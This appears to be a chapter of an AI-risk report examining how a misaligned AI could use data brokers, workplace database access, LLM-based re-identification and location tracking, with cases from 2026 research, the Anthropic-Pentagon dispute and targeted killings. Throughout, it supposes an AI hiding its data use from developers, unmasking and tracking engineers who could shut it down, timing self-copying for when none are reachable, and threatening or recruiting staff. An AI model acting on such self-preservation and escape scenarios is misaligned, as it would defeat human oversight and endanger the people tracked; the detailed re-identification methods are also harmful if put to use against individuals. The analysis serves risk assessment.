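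AI agents can break into systems without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The hack led to calls for regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026), and to a Senate hearing in September at which METR's president, Chris Painter, testified. A reaction like that would be a serious problem for an AI that needs to stay unnoticed. If it stole a customer database, its developers could realize something was wrong long before the data was of any use to it. Looking up a few addresses is much less risky.

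### Access that comes with the job

An employer that connects an AI to a database removes most of these obstacles. The employer has already collected or bought the records, signed any contracts and passed any checks. The AI has a legitimate reason to read personal files, which makes its searches harder to distinguish from ordinary work. The AI still counts as acting without human help, since the employer does not know that it is serving the AI's aim.

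Agents often receive more access than a task requires. According to 80,000 Hours, most people who use AI agents in technology companies give the agents all their own permissions and let them act without asking. This saves time, but an agent working for someone in customer support may then be able to open every customer file that person can.

METR's assessment of agents inside AI companies in early 2026 is the closest study of what an AI might do with this kind of access. METR examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It did not think they could have made one highly robust, because their means were insufficient.

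METR studied whether agents could run without permission and stay hidden, so its findings bear on personal data only indirectly. Reading a file the agent is allowed to read is easier than running a secret deployment, because a monitor may see nothing unusual. But using the file for weeks or months without being noticed would require much the same skills that METR found agents lacked. Agents may soon have those skills. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

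The largest collections that an employer might hand to an AI probably belong to governments. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) reports that many US agencies buy from data brokers. In September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on these purchases by intelligence agencies, including how much they spend and how much sensitive data they buy. Sherman argues that federal law enforcement should have to disclose as much about its purchases.

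The expert panel that reported to ODNI in 2022 found that the intelligence agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting, what types they had or what they were doing with them (Baumohl 2023, *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*). An agency in that position would struggle to say which records an AI could reach, or to recognise when the AI had read something it had no reason to read.

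The agencies have also been connecting their databases. Defense One (2026) describes a push over the past decade to remove barriers between them and speed up the sharing and analysis of intelligence. This would also let an AI with a single account see records that once required several.

An expert quoted in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) said that governments seeking information about their citizens used to be limited by how much data they could collect, but are now limited by how much they can analyse. Agencies have a strong reason to use language models for this analysis, and a dispute in 2026 showed how much one department wanted to do so.

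### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that US national security agencies were widely using the company's model Claude by February 2026, for work that included intelligence analysis and operational planning. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Anthropic's contracts forbade two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th.

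Bulk data seem to have been the last point of disagreement in the Pentagon talks. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, pressed for permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data on Americans, including their locations and browsing histories. The *Atlantic* also listed search histories, questions put to chatbots and credit card transactions, which an AI could compare with one another. Both reports rely on people who knew about the talks, and neither side has published a full record of them.

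Anthropic argued that AI changes what can be done with such data. Amodei observed that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that powerful AI can assemble these records, each perhaps harmless alone, into a full picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". In his view this is legal only because the law has not caught up. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and did not object to surveillance in general. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) cites a *New Yorker* article suggesting that Anthropic would have let its models analyse material from a foreign surveillance programme that also collects Americans' messages.

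The Pentagon argued mainly that the law already sets the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. Officials also worried about relying on a company that could withdraw its product. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports that defence leaders had realised how indispensable Anthropic was and what losing access could mean. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion, Michael cited the company's ability to change the model and its safeguards, as well as an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

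In March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. But on 4 March, after the talks had broken down, Michael wrote in an email that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on language, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the designations, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The dissenting judge thought that Congress had meant the law to address sabotage and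 deception, and that a contractor openly enforcing its own terms was doing neither. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In November Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

Whatever the outcome, the Pentagon can turn to other companies. OpenAI has said that its agreement with the department bans mass domestic surveillance. But in an excerpt on beSpacific from *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (2026) argues that such assurances rest on the unstated premise that analysing purchased records is not surveillance. Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Anthropic and three rivals asking whether they forbid government customers from using their models on commercial location and browsing data, according to The Spokesman-Review.

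Both sides were arguing about what people might do with an obedient AI. Anthropic feared misuse by the government, and the Pentagon feared interference by the supplier. If the AI were misaligned, the wording of the contract would matter less than which databases the model could open. A promise not to use Claude for surveillance restrains the officials who instruct it, but would not restrain a misaligned model with access to the records. A term that kept commercial data away from the model altogether would work whether or not the model was misaligned.

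The appeals court also noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The judges meant this as a reason to worry about Anthropic's influence. It also means that an agency that trusts one version will keep giving the same access to later versions, even though it has little means of checking their aims.

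An AI that gets data through its job would still have limited access. Public evidence shows that agencies buy bulk data, that they use language models for intelligence analysis, and that the Pentagon wanted to combine the two, but not how many purchased records any model can now read. A well-run agency would log each search, and a model on a closed network might be able to read a file but not send it anywhere. Even so, an AI that writes intelligence summaries could influence a decision by leaving something out. It would also be limited to the data its employer had collected. An AI that handles claims for an insurer sees only that insurer's customers, and an engineer whose decision it wanted to influence may be insured elsewhere.

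## How well can AI turn scattered records into named people?

Much of the data an AI could reach has no names attached. Broker files list phones by advertising ID, and forums list members by username. *Re-identification* means linking such a record to the person it describes. Skilled people have done this for decades, though slowly. In 2026, several research groups measured how well AI models do it on their own.

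### Why a few facts are enough

A fact that halves the number of people who could fit a description provides one *bit* of information. Singling out one American takes about 28 bits, because halving the US population of roughly 340 million 28 times leaves about one person. Someone's sex provides one bit. A full date of birth provides nearly 15, because it has around 30,000 possible values. A US postcode also provides about 15, because there are more than 30,000 of them. Together, the three facts provide just over 30 bits, slightly more than the 28 needed.

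The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, birth date and sex together uniquely identify 87 per cent of Americans. Simple arithmetic suggests that nearly everyone would be unique if people were spread evenly across postcodes and birth dates, but a college town, for example, has thousands of residents of almost the same age.

Rare facts help identify a person far more than common ones do. Knowing that an American works for a particular firm with 1,000 employees gives about 18 bits of identifying information, while knowing that an Australian is interested in sport, as two-thirds of Australians are, gives about half a bit. Facts also overlap, so someone's home town adds little once their postcode is known.

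In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified customers in a set of film ratings that Netflix had published without names by comparing the ratings with public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method gave extra weight to obscure films, allowed for small differences in ratings and dates, and accepted a match only if the best candidate fit much better than the next best.

People's movements are just as distinctive. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) cites a later study in which four points still singled out up to 93 per cent of people in a dataset covering a whole country.

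Four points are enough to pick out one person's phone trace, but naming that person requires someone who already knows who was at those places, or a second record with a name on it. This used to be hard. In a 2007 study, John Krumm inferred the homes of 172 drivers from two weeks of GPS traces, looked the locations up in a free online directory, and named about 5 per cent of the drivers. His software often picked the wrong address, and the directory had no entry for 43 per cent of the addresses the drivers gave.

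### Matching accounts in four stages

The Netflix attack needed tidy tables of films, scores and dates. General-purpose AI agents can now carry it out from plain instructions. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents two of a customer's ratings, with errors added, and asked them to find the matching record among 1,000. GPT-5 succeeded 79 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 per cent for the original method. With four or more ratings, all the methods did well.

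Most of what people reveal about themselves is in ordinary prose, which the original method could not use. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, kept its overall logic but gave language models the parts that used to require a table or a person. Their method has four stages:

- **Extract.** A model reads everything an account has posted and writes a short profile. It includes details the person mentioned only in passing, such as a city, a former employer or a pet.
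- **Search.** Software turns each profile into a list of numbers, so that similar profiles get similar numbers. It then picks the closest candidates from a pool that may contain tens of thousands.
- **Reason.** A model compares the shortlist with the target and chooses the likeliest match or none. A stronger model then checks the choice.
- **Calibrate.** Each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the attacker discards those below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer matches, but more of them are right.

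The researchers tested the method on 987 LinkedIn profiles and a pool of about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They knew the correct matches because the account holders had posted links to their own LinkedIn pages, and they removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. They measured how many accounts each method could find if 99 per cent of its answers had to be right. An adapted version of the Netflix attack found 0.1 per cent. The first two stages of the new method found 4.4 per cent, and adding the reasoning stage raised this to 45.1 per cent. Two programmers in the same city can have similar numbers, but a model that reads both profiles can detect that one was still at school when the other changed jobs.

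This test started with a named person and looked for an account that did not show her name. An AI with a particular opponent would have reason to do the same. For example, it might look for anonymous posts by an engineer it knew could shut it down.

The task gets only gradually harder as the pool of candidates grows. When the researchers required 90 per cent precision, recall fell from 68 per cent among 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent among 89,000. Each tenfold increase in the pool requires another 3.3 bits of information, and it lowered the method's recall by roughly nine percentage points. Extending that trend gives 45 per cent among a million candidates and 27 per cent among 100 million, although the researchers tested nothing close to a pool of 100 million.

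How much a person had written made a bigger difference. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split the history of each Reddit user who discussed films in two, then tried to match the two parts using only opinions about films. At 90 per cent precision, they matched 3 per cent of users who had mentioned a single film in both parts and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### Naming people from the open web

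An AI will not always have a list of candidates. In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues gave an agent a web search tool and summaries of 338 Hacker News users, again with direct identifiers removed. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67 per cent at 90 per cent precision. It gave no name for nearly all the rest.

Each profile cost between $1 and $4 to investigate. All 338 would therefore cost $338 to $1,352, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. These figures include the failed attempts, but not the work of finding out which 25 answers were wrong.

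The researchers acknowledge that these users were easier to identify than people who are trying to stay anonymous. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page has little reason to hide an employer or a home town, and the researchers left such details in. The agent also did worse on two small groups of Reddit users. It correctly named 13 of 25 academics, but only 72 per cent of its answers were right, and it named 9 of 36 people who had discussed their careers.

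In December 2025, Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals about how they used AI, withholding their names and redacting some other identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tested whether AI could identify the 125 scientists among them. One model picked out 24 interviews that discussed published work, and an agent then searched the web for matching publications. The agent reported very high confidence in seven matches, and Li accepted six of them after checking by hand. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

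Some of the six matching publications were theses with a single author, but a paper with several authors may not show which one was interviewed. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the interviewees in 33 of the same interviews, and judged nine identifications correct and two wrong. Both counts rest on the researchers' judgement, because Anthropic has not published the names. The company told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their interviews, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

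In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether AI models could identify 822 people whose names the researchers already knew. These people had held public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. A model used facts from those pages to write a fictional interview for each person, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, some of which used the same model with different settings. The best five each named between 47 and 48 per cent of the people.

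The models' confidence ratings often showed which names were likely to be right. In six configurations, only 18 to 45 per cent of all proposed names were right, but 89 to 97 per cent of those marked as high or very high confidence were. An AI could therefore discard most of its mistakes without consulting anyone. This did not work for every model, as one became more confident and less accurate when it lost access to web search.

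Removing names from a text gives limited protection. Wen and Li used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. At least one model could still solve 85 per cent of them, because an ordinary description of a job, a project and a period of time was often enough. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the models' average accuracy from 75 to 34 per cent, although some models treated the false details as transcription errors.

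The 822 people had all sought publicity, so the 48 per cent figure is a poor guide to the rate for the general public. When Wen and Li searched for all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviewees, they found 43 matches (3.4 per cent) that were consistent across repeated runs. The comparison is rough, because they used smaller models for the real interviews and could not confirm the answers. Still, it suggests that success depends heavily on what a person has made public. Among the 822, the average configuration confidently and correctly named about half of the professors but only 6 per cent of the actors, who share their film credits with many colleagues.

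Once the right person appeared in the search results, the models named that person 91 per cent of the time. Their main difficulty was finding the relevant page. Many of the people an AI might care about, such as AI researchers, executives and elected officials, have plenty of pages about them, but a technician at a data centre or an intelligence officer may have almost none.

### Naming the owner of a phone

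Location traces usually show where someone sleeps and works. Thees and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could use them to find a person's name. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone positions around each person's real home and, if they had one, workplace. The agent identified where the phone was at night and during working hours, and converted those locations into addresses. It checked an official register to see how many households shared the home address, then searched public directories and employers' websites for someone who matched both places. The agent stopped if the evidence was too weak.

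The agent named 19 people, 18 of them correctly. Recall was 42 per cent and precision 95 per cent, though one error in 19 names is too little data for a reliable error rate. The researchers had searched for the volunteers by hand and judged that 25 could be fully identified, so the agent found 72 per cent of those. An attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, or about $5.35 per correct name.

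Real traces could be harder or easier to link to names than the simulated ones. The simulated traces covered home and work thoroughly, whereas the one-day broker sample that European journalists obtained held about eight points per phone, many of them imprecise. Nearly half of the volunteers lived in single-household buildings, which are the easiest to link to a name, and many countries have no public register like the Swiss one. But real traces also show visits to clubs, schools and places of worship, which could help distinguish two people at the same address. The agent used only free sources, while an AI with money could buy names already matched to advertising IDs where a broker sells them.

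### When the right person may be missing

In the Hacker News matching test, every target had an account in the pool. An AI searching for the anonymous accounts of a thousand officials would not know how many of them had one. People who are missing from a database can only produce wrong matches, so precision falls as they become more common. Lermen and colleagues express this as

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

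Here *π* is the share of targets in the database and *R* is recall. *M* is the rate of wrong guesses about targets in the database, and *F* is the rate of wrong guesses about targets outside it.

At 99 per cent precision, the matching test gave a recall of about 45 per cent and a wrong-guess rate of about 0.45 per cent. It could not measure *F*, because no target was missing. Suppose *F* is also 0.45 per cent. An AI that searched for 10,000 people would then get these results:

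| Share of targets in the database | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,500 | 45 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 450 | 45 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 1 | 45 | 1% |

As with brokers' labels for rare illnesses, most matches are wrong once the right ones are rare enough.

Using the same error rate for people missing from the pool is an assumption, and it may understate the attacker's errors. The right person, if present, usually matches better than anyone who merely resembles her, so the closest lookalike has less competition when she is absent. Lermen and colleagues argue that error rates should carry over from their test users to other internet users, but that is a different question from whether they carry over from present targets to missing ones.

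An attacker can also raise the confidence threshold, which the researchers' analysis allows for. They split Reddit users' histories in time and ran the method on 5,000 users who had a match in the pool and 5,000 who did not. They concluded that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the method could still find at least 9 per cent of the matchable users at 90 per cent precision. That looks far better than the 1 per cent precision in the last row of the table.

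Part of the difference is real, since a stricter threshold gives up most of the correct matches to avoid wrong ones. But the result is less certain than it looks. To reach 90 per cent precision when matches are that rare, the method could wrongly match only about one missing person in a million. A test with 5,000 missing people cannot measure such a low rate. Its best possible result is no wrong matches at that threshold, which would still happen about 5 per cent of the time if the true rate were 0.06 per cent. At that rate, precision would be between 1 and 2 per cent. If one target in 100 had a match, precision would be about 60 per cent at the same pessimistic rate. The evidence is fairly good for uncommon matches but weak for extremely rare ones, where the researchers offer only a conjecture.

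A second check could remove most of the wrong matches from many of these searches. Suppose an AI has 45 right matches and 45 wrong ones, and compares them with an independent source that confirms 90 per cent of the right matches and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. It would keep about 40 right matches and 2 wrong ones. The check is easy if the AI only has to read another web page, but if it has to contact the person, a wrong guess could expose the AI.

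### What AI adds to a good investigator

Lermen and colleagues think that language models have mainly made re-identification cheaper. Their method uses clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but it takes minutes where a person might need hours. A stalker or a government could always have paid for those hours to find one important target, so the change is greatest for the thousands of people who were never worth the expense of identifying.

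For an AI acting without help, re-identification can be useful even if it is no better than a detective's. An AI that could not do this work itself would have to hire an investigator, who might wonder who the client was.

Some models also link records without being asked, which could make a hostile search harder to spot because a log of linked records would be weak evidence of bad intent. Ko and colleagues gave three models pairs of tables, one of them anonymised, and a routine question such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. One person appeared in both tables. Claude 4.5 pointed out the match in 77 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 13 per cent, though the match was easy to find because each table had only ten rows. An instruction to protect privacy cut the rates to 7 per cent and zero, but a misaligned AI might ignore such an instruction.

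Newer results suggest that models are also learning to recognise people's writing from memory, on a scale no human investigator can match. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models a single piece of writing, with no web search and no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55 per cent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote which had ever been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It recognised the reviewers by their style and subject matter, using what it had learned about them elsewhere.

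The same model gave the right username for 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 17 per cent. A username leads to the account's other posts, which a method like that of Lermen and colleagues could then use to try to find the person's real name.

A model's ability to identify an anonymous writer depends on how much of that person's writing it has seen. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69 per cent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2 per cent of comments by people who had not posted there. This ability therefore poses little threat to someone who rarely writes in public. The data needed to identify a prolific writer are already in the model, and deleting old posts will not remove them. The model would not need a data broker or a leaked file to recognise that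 writer's next anonymous post.

In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go, what they buy and whom they talk to, from spying, which reveals what they say. Phones and payment cards made surveillance automatic, so companies and governments could apply it to everyone. Spying remained selective because somebody still had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them. Schneier argues that AI removes this limit because it can summarise millions of conversations, sort them by topic and search them years later. He suggests, for example, that it could uncover an organisation's structure by finding who gives similar instructions to a group of people and whom that group passes them on to.

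Schneier argues his case without measurements, but the experiments on forum posts and interviews support his point about labour. In those experiments, models read large amounts of unstructured text for a few dollars a person and extracted facts that used to require a patient human reader. His examples also require access to conversations, which commercial data brokers mostly do not sell. An AI outside any organisation would have to obtain leaked messages or break into the systems that store them. An AI that already summarises a company's meetings and email would have access to those conversations, and could work out who was likely to decide whether to shut it down.

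Relying on human readers also limited what the people in charge could do with such material. A security service that wanted to read everyone's messages had to employ thousands of analysts, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. An AI that reads the messages itself doesn't need analysts to cooperate.

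## What could an AI do with location data and home addresses?

Once an AI has identified a phone's owner, it can use the phone's past locations to learn how that person lives. Armies, activists and killers have all used such location records or home addresses. Their cases show what an AI could learn from this data, and what else these people needed before they could make use of it.

### What a movement trace reveals

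Intelligence officers call a description of someone's regular movements a *pattern of life*. To build one, an analyst sorts a phone's positions by weekday and hour. The home and workplace appear first, then less frequent trips, such as to a gym on Tuesdays or a parent's house on Sundays. The pattern makes departures from it easy to see. If an engineer who could shut down an AI normally leaves the office at six, a night spent there might mean she has found a problem. A week away from home probably means a holiday, when she will be slower to respond.

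Detecting a meeting requires location data from at least two people. Suppose two engineers eat at the same café once a week, each on a weekday picked at random. They would choose the same day about one week in five, so the chance of a match eight weeks in a row is about 1 in 390,000. Eight straight matches could mean that they are meeting, or that something else brings them both there on the same day, such as a class nearby on Thursdays.

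Commercial data would usually miss a one-off meeting, though that is often the most useful kind for an AI to know about. In the one-day broker sample that European journalists obtained, the average phone appeared about eight times. If those points fell in eight different hours chosen at random, a phone would have a one in three chance of appearing in any given hour. Two phones would both appear in that hour one time in nine, and all five phones at a five-person meeting one time in 243. A weekly meeting of two people would show up five or six times in a year. Some phones report far more often than average and others never appear, but bulk data are generally better at revealing habits than one-off meetings.

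With location data on many people, an analyst can map an organisation by linking those who meet often. Clusters of links suggest teams. Someone whose links join several clusters may carry decisions between them, even with a modest job title. The News International's *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times report, describes how Israel applied this method, called social network analysis, to billions of data points in search of "unlikely centres of decision-making gravity" in Iran. An AI might use the same method to find the adviser whom a company's head of security always consults.

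People's movements can also reveal their plans. In 2016 a contractor showed senior US officers that he could follow phones from special operations bases to an abandoned cement factory in Syria, according to a letter to the Pentagon led by Wyden (2026). American and allied forces were reportedly using the factory as a staging area. Anyone who bought the data could learn where to look, though not what the soldiers would do next.

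### Phones in a war zone

In April 2026, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Congress of several reports that adversaries were exploiting commercial location data against its personnel during the war between the United States and Iran. Wyden and 13 other members of Congress made the answer public in May and called it the first confirmation of such use from an active war zone. In its brief answer, Central Command did not name the adversaries or connect the data to any particular attack, and its wording covers watching troops as well as targeting them.

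In the Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026), a US official said that actors linked to Iran had probably used advertising databases to track phones in Iraqi Kurdistan. Iran may have used the data to work out which hotels housed US government staff and contractors. Iran and its allied militias hit several hotels in the region, injuring some Americans. But another US official denied that data tracking had played a significant role in the attacks.

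If the data helped Iran, they helped it choose targets, but people still had to build and launch the missiles and drones. Iran also had other ways to find hotels where Americans were staying. The Financial Times mentions human spotters, Facebook posts and hotel reviews by personnel, and a public database of US government spending that listed contracts with one of the hotels hit in Bahrain. An analyst told Middle East Eye that a hotel attack in Bahrain suggested some human intelligence-gathering. For bases, Iran had a reconnaissance satellite bought from China, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 18, 2026* (2026). Phone data may have made the search quicker, but Iran could probably have found many of the same targets without them.

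The US military has since tried to stop location data from its phones being sold. By early September, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Special Operations Command had all told Congress that they disable advertising IDs on the phones they issue. But Wyden and Harrigan (2026) wrote that month that, according to recent reports, location data from military sites were still on sale. They offered three possible explanations. Some parts of the military may have disabled the IDs only recently (the Air Force did so in July) or incompletely. Brokers may be able to recognise a phone by other technical details. Or the data may come entirely from personal phones that troops and contractors bring with them.

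Nobody has publicly established which explanation is right, so the finding does not show that anyone followed a phone whose advertising ID was off. An advertising technology specialist quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US military turns off location trackers on devices* thought the change would keep military phones out of many bulk sales, although apps might still track them in more complicated ways. The third explanation would matter most for an AI trying to watch an organisation, because an employer can configure the phones it owns, but one person's private phone can still reveal where a whole team is.

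### Tracking leaders through their guards

Israel's campaign against Iran's leaders is the strongest evidence of what movement data can do, although Israel got the data by hacking, not from brokers. During the June 2025 war, senior Iranians knew phones were dangerous and avoided carrying them. Israel followed their drivers and bodyguards instead, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel targeted top Iranian leaders by hacking, tracing their bodyguards’ phones*, which summarises a New York Times investigation.

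The News International reports that Israel had also hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras. Software used the images and other data to compile files on senior officials' guards, listing each guard's address, working hours, route to work and the people they usually protected. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) describes a classified AI system that searches all this material for clues to leaders' movements. A former Israeli intelligence officer said AI had let Israel use data that was "previously impossible to process".

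To kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, Israel still needed more than knowledge of his routine. Khamenei met his closest advisers almost every week, and Israel had watched these meetings for much of the previous year, but it learned only at the last minute that this one had moved from the evening to the morning. A broker's two-day-old file would have missed the change. Data from cameras and phone networks then indicated that officials were on their way, and the CIA had a human source who could confirm it. Aircraft then fired as many as 30 missiles. Israel might have managed with informants alone, as intelligence services did for most of history, but officials said that tracking a target used to be slow and produce many false sightings.

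The killings gave Israel less leverage than one might expect. Israel says it killed more than 250 senior Iranian officials in the first month of the war, but Israeli officials still described the Iranian government as stable, and more militant subordinates often replaced the dead. Similarly, an AI that killed the one engineer with authority to shut it down would probably then face her deputy, who would be on guard.

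Bodyguards have exposed Western leaders too. In October 2024 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that it had identified bodyguards of the French, American and Russian presidents through Strava, an app on which people publish their runs. One American agent had gone running from a San Francisco hotel a few hours before President Biden arrived there. Other runs revealed that President Macron had spent a private weekend in a Normandy resort. Hotel staff and local police would have known about such visits, but the app let strangers in other countries find out about them.

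Le Monde's reporters only published what they found, so the case shows how an attacker could locate a president but not how to get past the guards. In July 2023 a gunman killed Stanislav Rzhitsky, a former Russian submarine commander, while Rzhitsky was out running. Rzhitsky had published his usual routes on Strava, though it is unclear whether the killer used them.

### A priest's phone

Location data can be used against someone without violence, as it was against Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill in 2021. Burrill resigned as the top administrator of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops after The Pillar, a Catholic news site, bought or was given commercial records in which a phone it linked to him used Grindr almost daily during parts of three years. According to an extract quoted by Catholic Moral Theology, some of the signals came from his office and his official residence.

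Boorstein and Kelly (2023) later found that a group of wealthy Colorado Catholics had spent at least $4 million on a wider project to identify priests who used such apps. Some members had also been involved in exposing Burrill. The group looked for phones that spent several nights at a priests' residence and checked where else those phones went. Its president took the results to bishops, whose knowledge of where their priests lived and worked helped match phones with people.

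The group relied almost entirely on the data, and nobody had to go near Burrill. Boorstein and Kelly mention no other evidence against him. Without the records, the group would have needed someone who knew about his private life and was willing to talk. An AI could repeat most of the steps today for less money, since the agent tested by Thees and colleagues named the owners of simulated phone traces for about five dollars each.

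The records showed only when and where the phone had opened the app, not whether Burrill had spoken to or met anyone. He lost his job over them because his employer expected its priests to be celibate, and even so his bishop put him in charge of a parish the following June. The same records would have done little harm to a software engineer whose colleagues knew he was gay.

### Attacks on judges and legislators

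A home address is much simpler than a movement trace, but people have killed with little more information than that. In July 2020 a lawyer who had once appeared before Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, came to her door dressed as a delivery driver. He killed her son and wounded her husband. Salas later said he had compiled a dossier on the family that included where they lived and which church they attended.

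In June 2025 a gunman disguised as a police officer killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband at home, and wounded another legislator and his wife. According to an FBI affidavit, the suspect's notebooks contained the names of dozens of officials and a list of people-search sites. Those sites may have saved him time, but he could have found both addresses without them, since Hortman's was on her campaign website and the other legislator's was on his official page.

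Prosecutors say the gunman drove to four homes that night. The legislator who lived at one of them was away, and the gunman left another after a police officer pulled up. With fresh location data, he might have known which houses were empty, but he would still have had to drive to the others and get someone to open the door. Having an address also doesn't make someone willing to attack the person who lives there. In 2022 an armed would-be attacker who had found Justice Brett Kavanaugh's address online travelled from California to the justice's street, saw marshals outside the house and called the emergency services to confess.

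Home addresses can also be used to frighten people from a distance. In 2025 several federal judges received pizzas at home that they had not ordered, some in the name of Salas's dead son. The sender wanted them to know that he could find them, and needed only their addresses and a delivery firm that serves any customer. This is one of the few uses of an address that an unaided AI could carry out completely. It is doubtful that the AI would gain anything, since the judges spoke out and the US Marshals opened an investigation.

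### What changes without a body

In each of the killings, somebody had to drive to a house, fly an aircraft or pull a trigger. An AI would have to get people to do such things, or control machines that could. During the June 2025 war, Israel redirected missiles in mid-flight as their targets moved. An AI that commanded weapons could likewise use live location data to strike moving targets, though most of its power would then come from the weapons rather than the data.

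An AI that controls no machines could use location data to predict what people will do, time its own actions and choose whom to deal with. As an invented example, suppose any of five engineers can shut an AI down, and each is unreachable 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All five would then be unreachable 0.24 per cent of the time, or about 21 hours a year. If the AI began copying itself at a random moment, someone would almost certainly be able to stop it, but if it knew where all five engineers were, it could wait until none of them could be reached.

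The advantage disappears quickly when data are missing. If the AI could follow only three of the five, even at its best moment there would be a 91 per cent chance that at least one of the other two was available. It would also need current positions, because last month's file would not show who is on a plane tonight. A company that takes the danger seriously keeps someone on call at all hours, so the AI would find no time when everyone was unavailable.

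An AI could use old data to choose whom to target, because people's homes, workplaces and habits change slowly. It could find out which engineers work at the data centre where it runs, or which official regularly meets with the company's executives, and then try to persuade, threaten or recruit them.

In *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too*, Sherman (2026) argues that having data is very different from having the money, computing power, background knowledge and analytical methods to use them, which is why he worries most about states. A capable AI could do much of the analysis itself. What it could learn would therefore be closer to what an intelligence service could learn than to what a lone stalker could, although it could do less in person than the stalker. Sherman also describes a Chinese company, MizarVision, that used AI and openly available material to catalogue aircraft,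 ships and missile defences at US bases. An AI trying to anticipate a large organisation's actions might not need personal data at all.

### The fog of war

Some writers on AI risk use a chess variant to make a stronger case that surveillance would help an AI. Black sees the whole board, but White sees only its own pieces and Black's pawns. White isn't told when Black's other pieces move unless they capture something or give check, so it has to guess where they are. This advantage could let a weaker player beat a stronger one. In the analogy, Black is an AI that has hacked phones and other devices, so it always knows what people are planning and doesn't have to spend effort guessing.

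The analogy is right that seeing the board can make up for a lack of skill. It assumes far more than commercial location data provide, however. A chess player who sees every piece knows every threat, because the rules fix what each piece can do and both sides want checkmate. Phone locations show where some of the pieces were, perhaps two days ago, and nothing about what their owners intend. Engineers can decide to shut an AI down without leaving their desks, and to anyone tracking their phones it would look like an ordinary afternoon. In March 2026 Israel bombed a building in the Iranian city of Qom where it had expected a clerical assembly to choose the next supreme leader. The members were unhurt because they had met online. (An Israeli official said the aim had been only to stop the meeting.)

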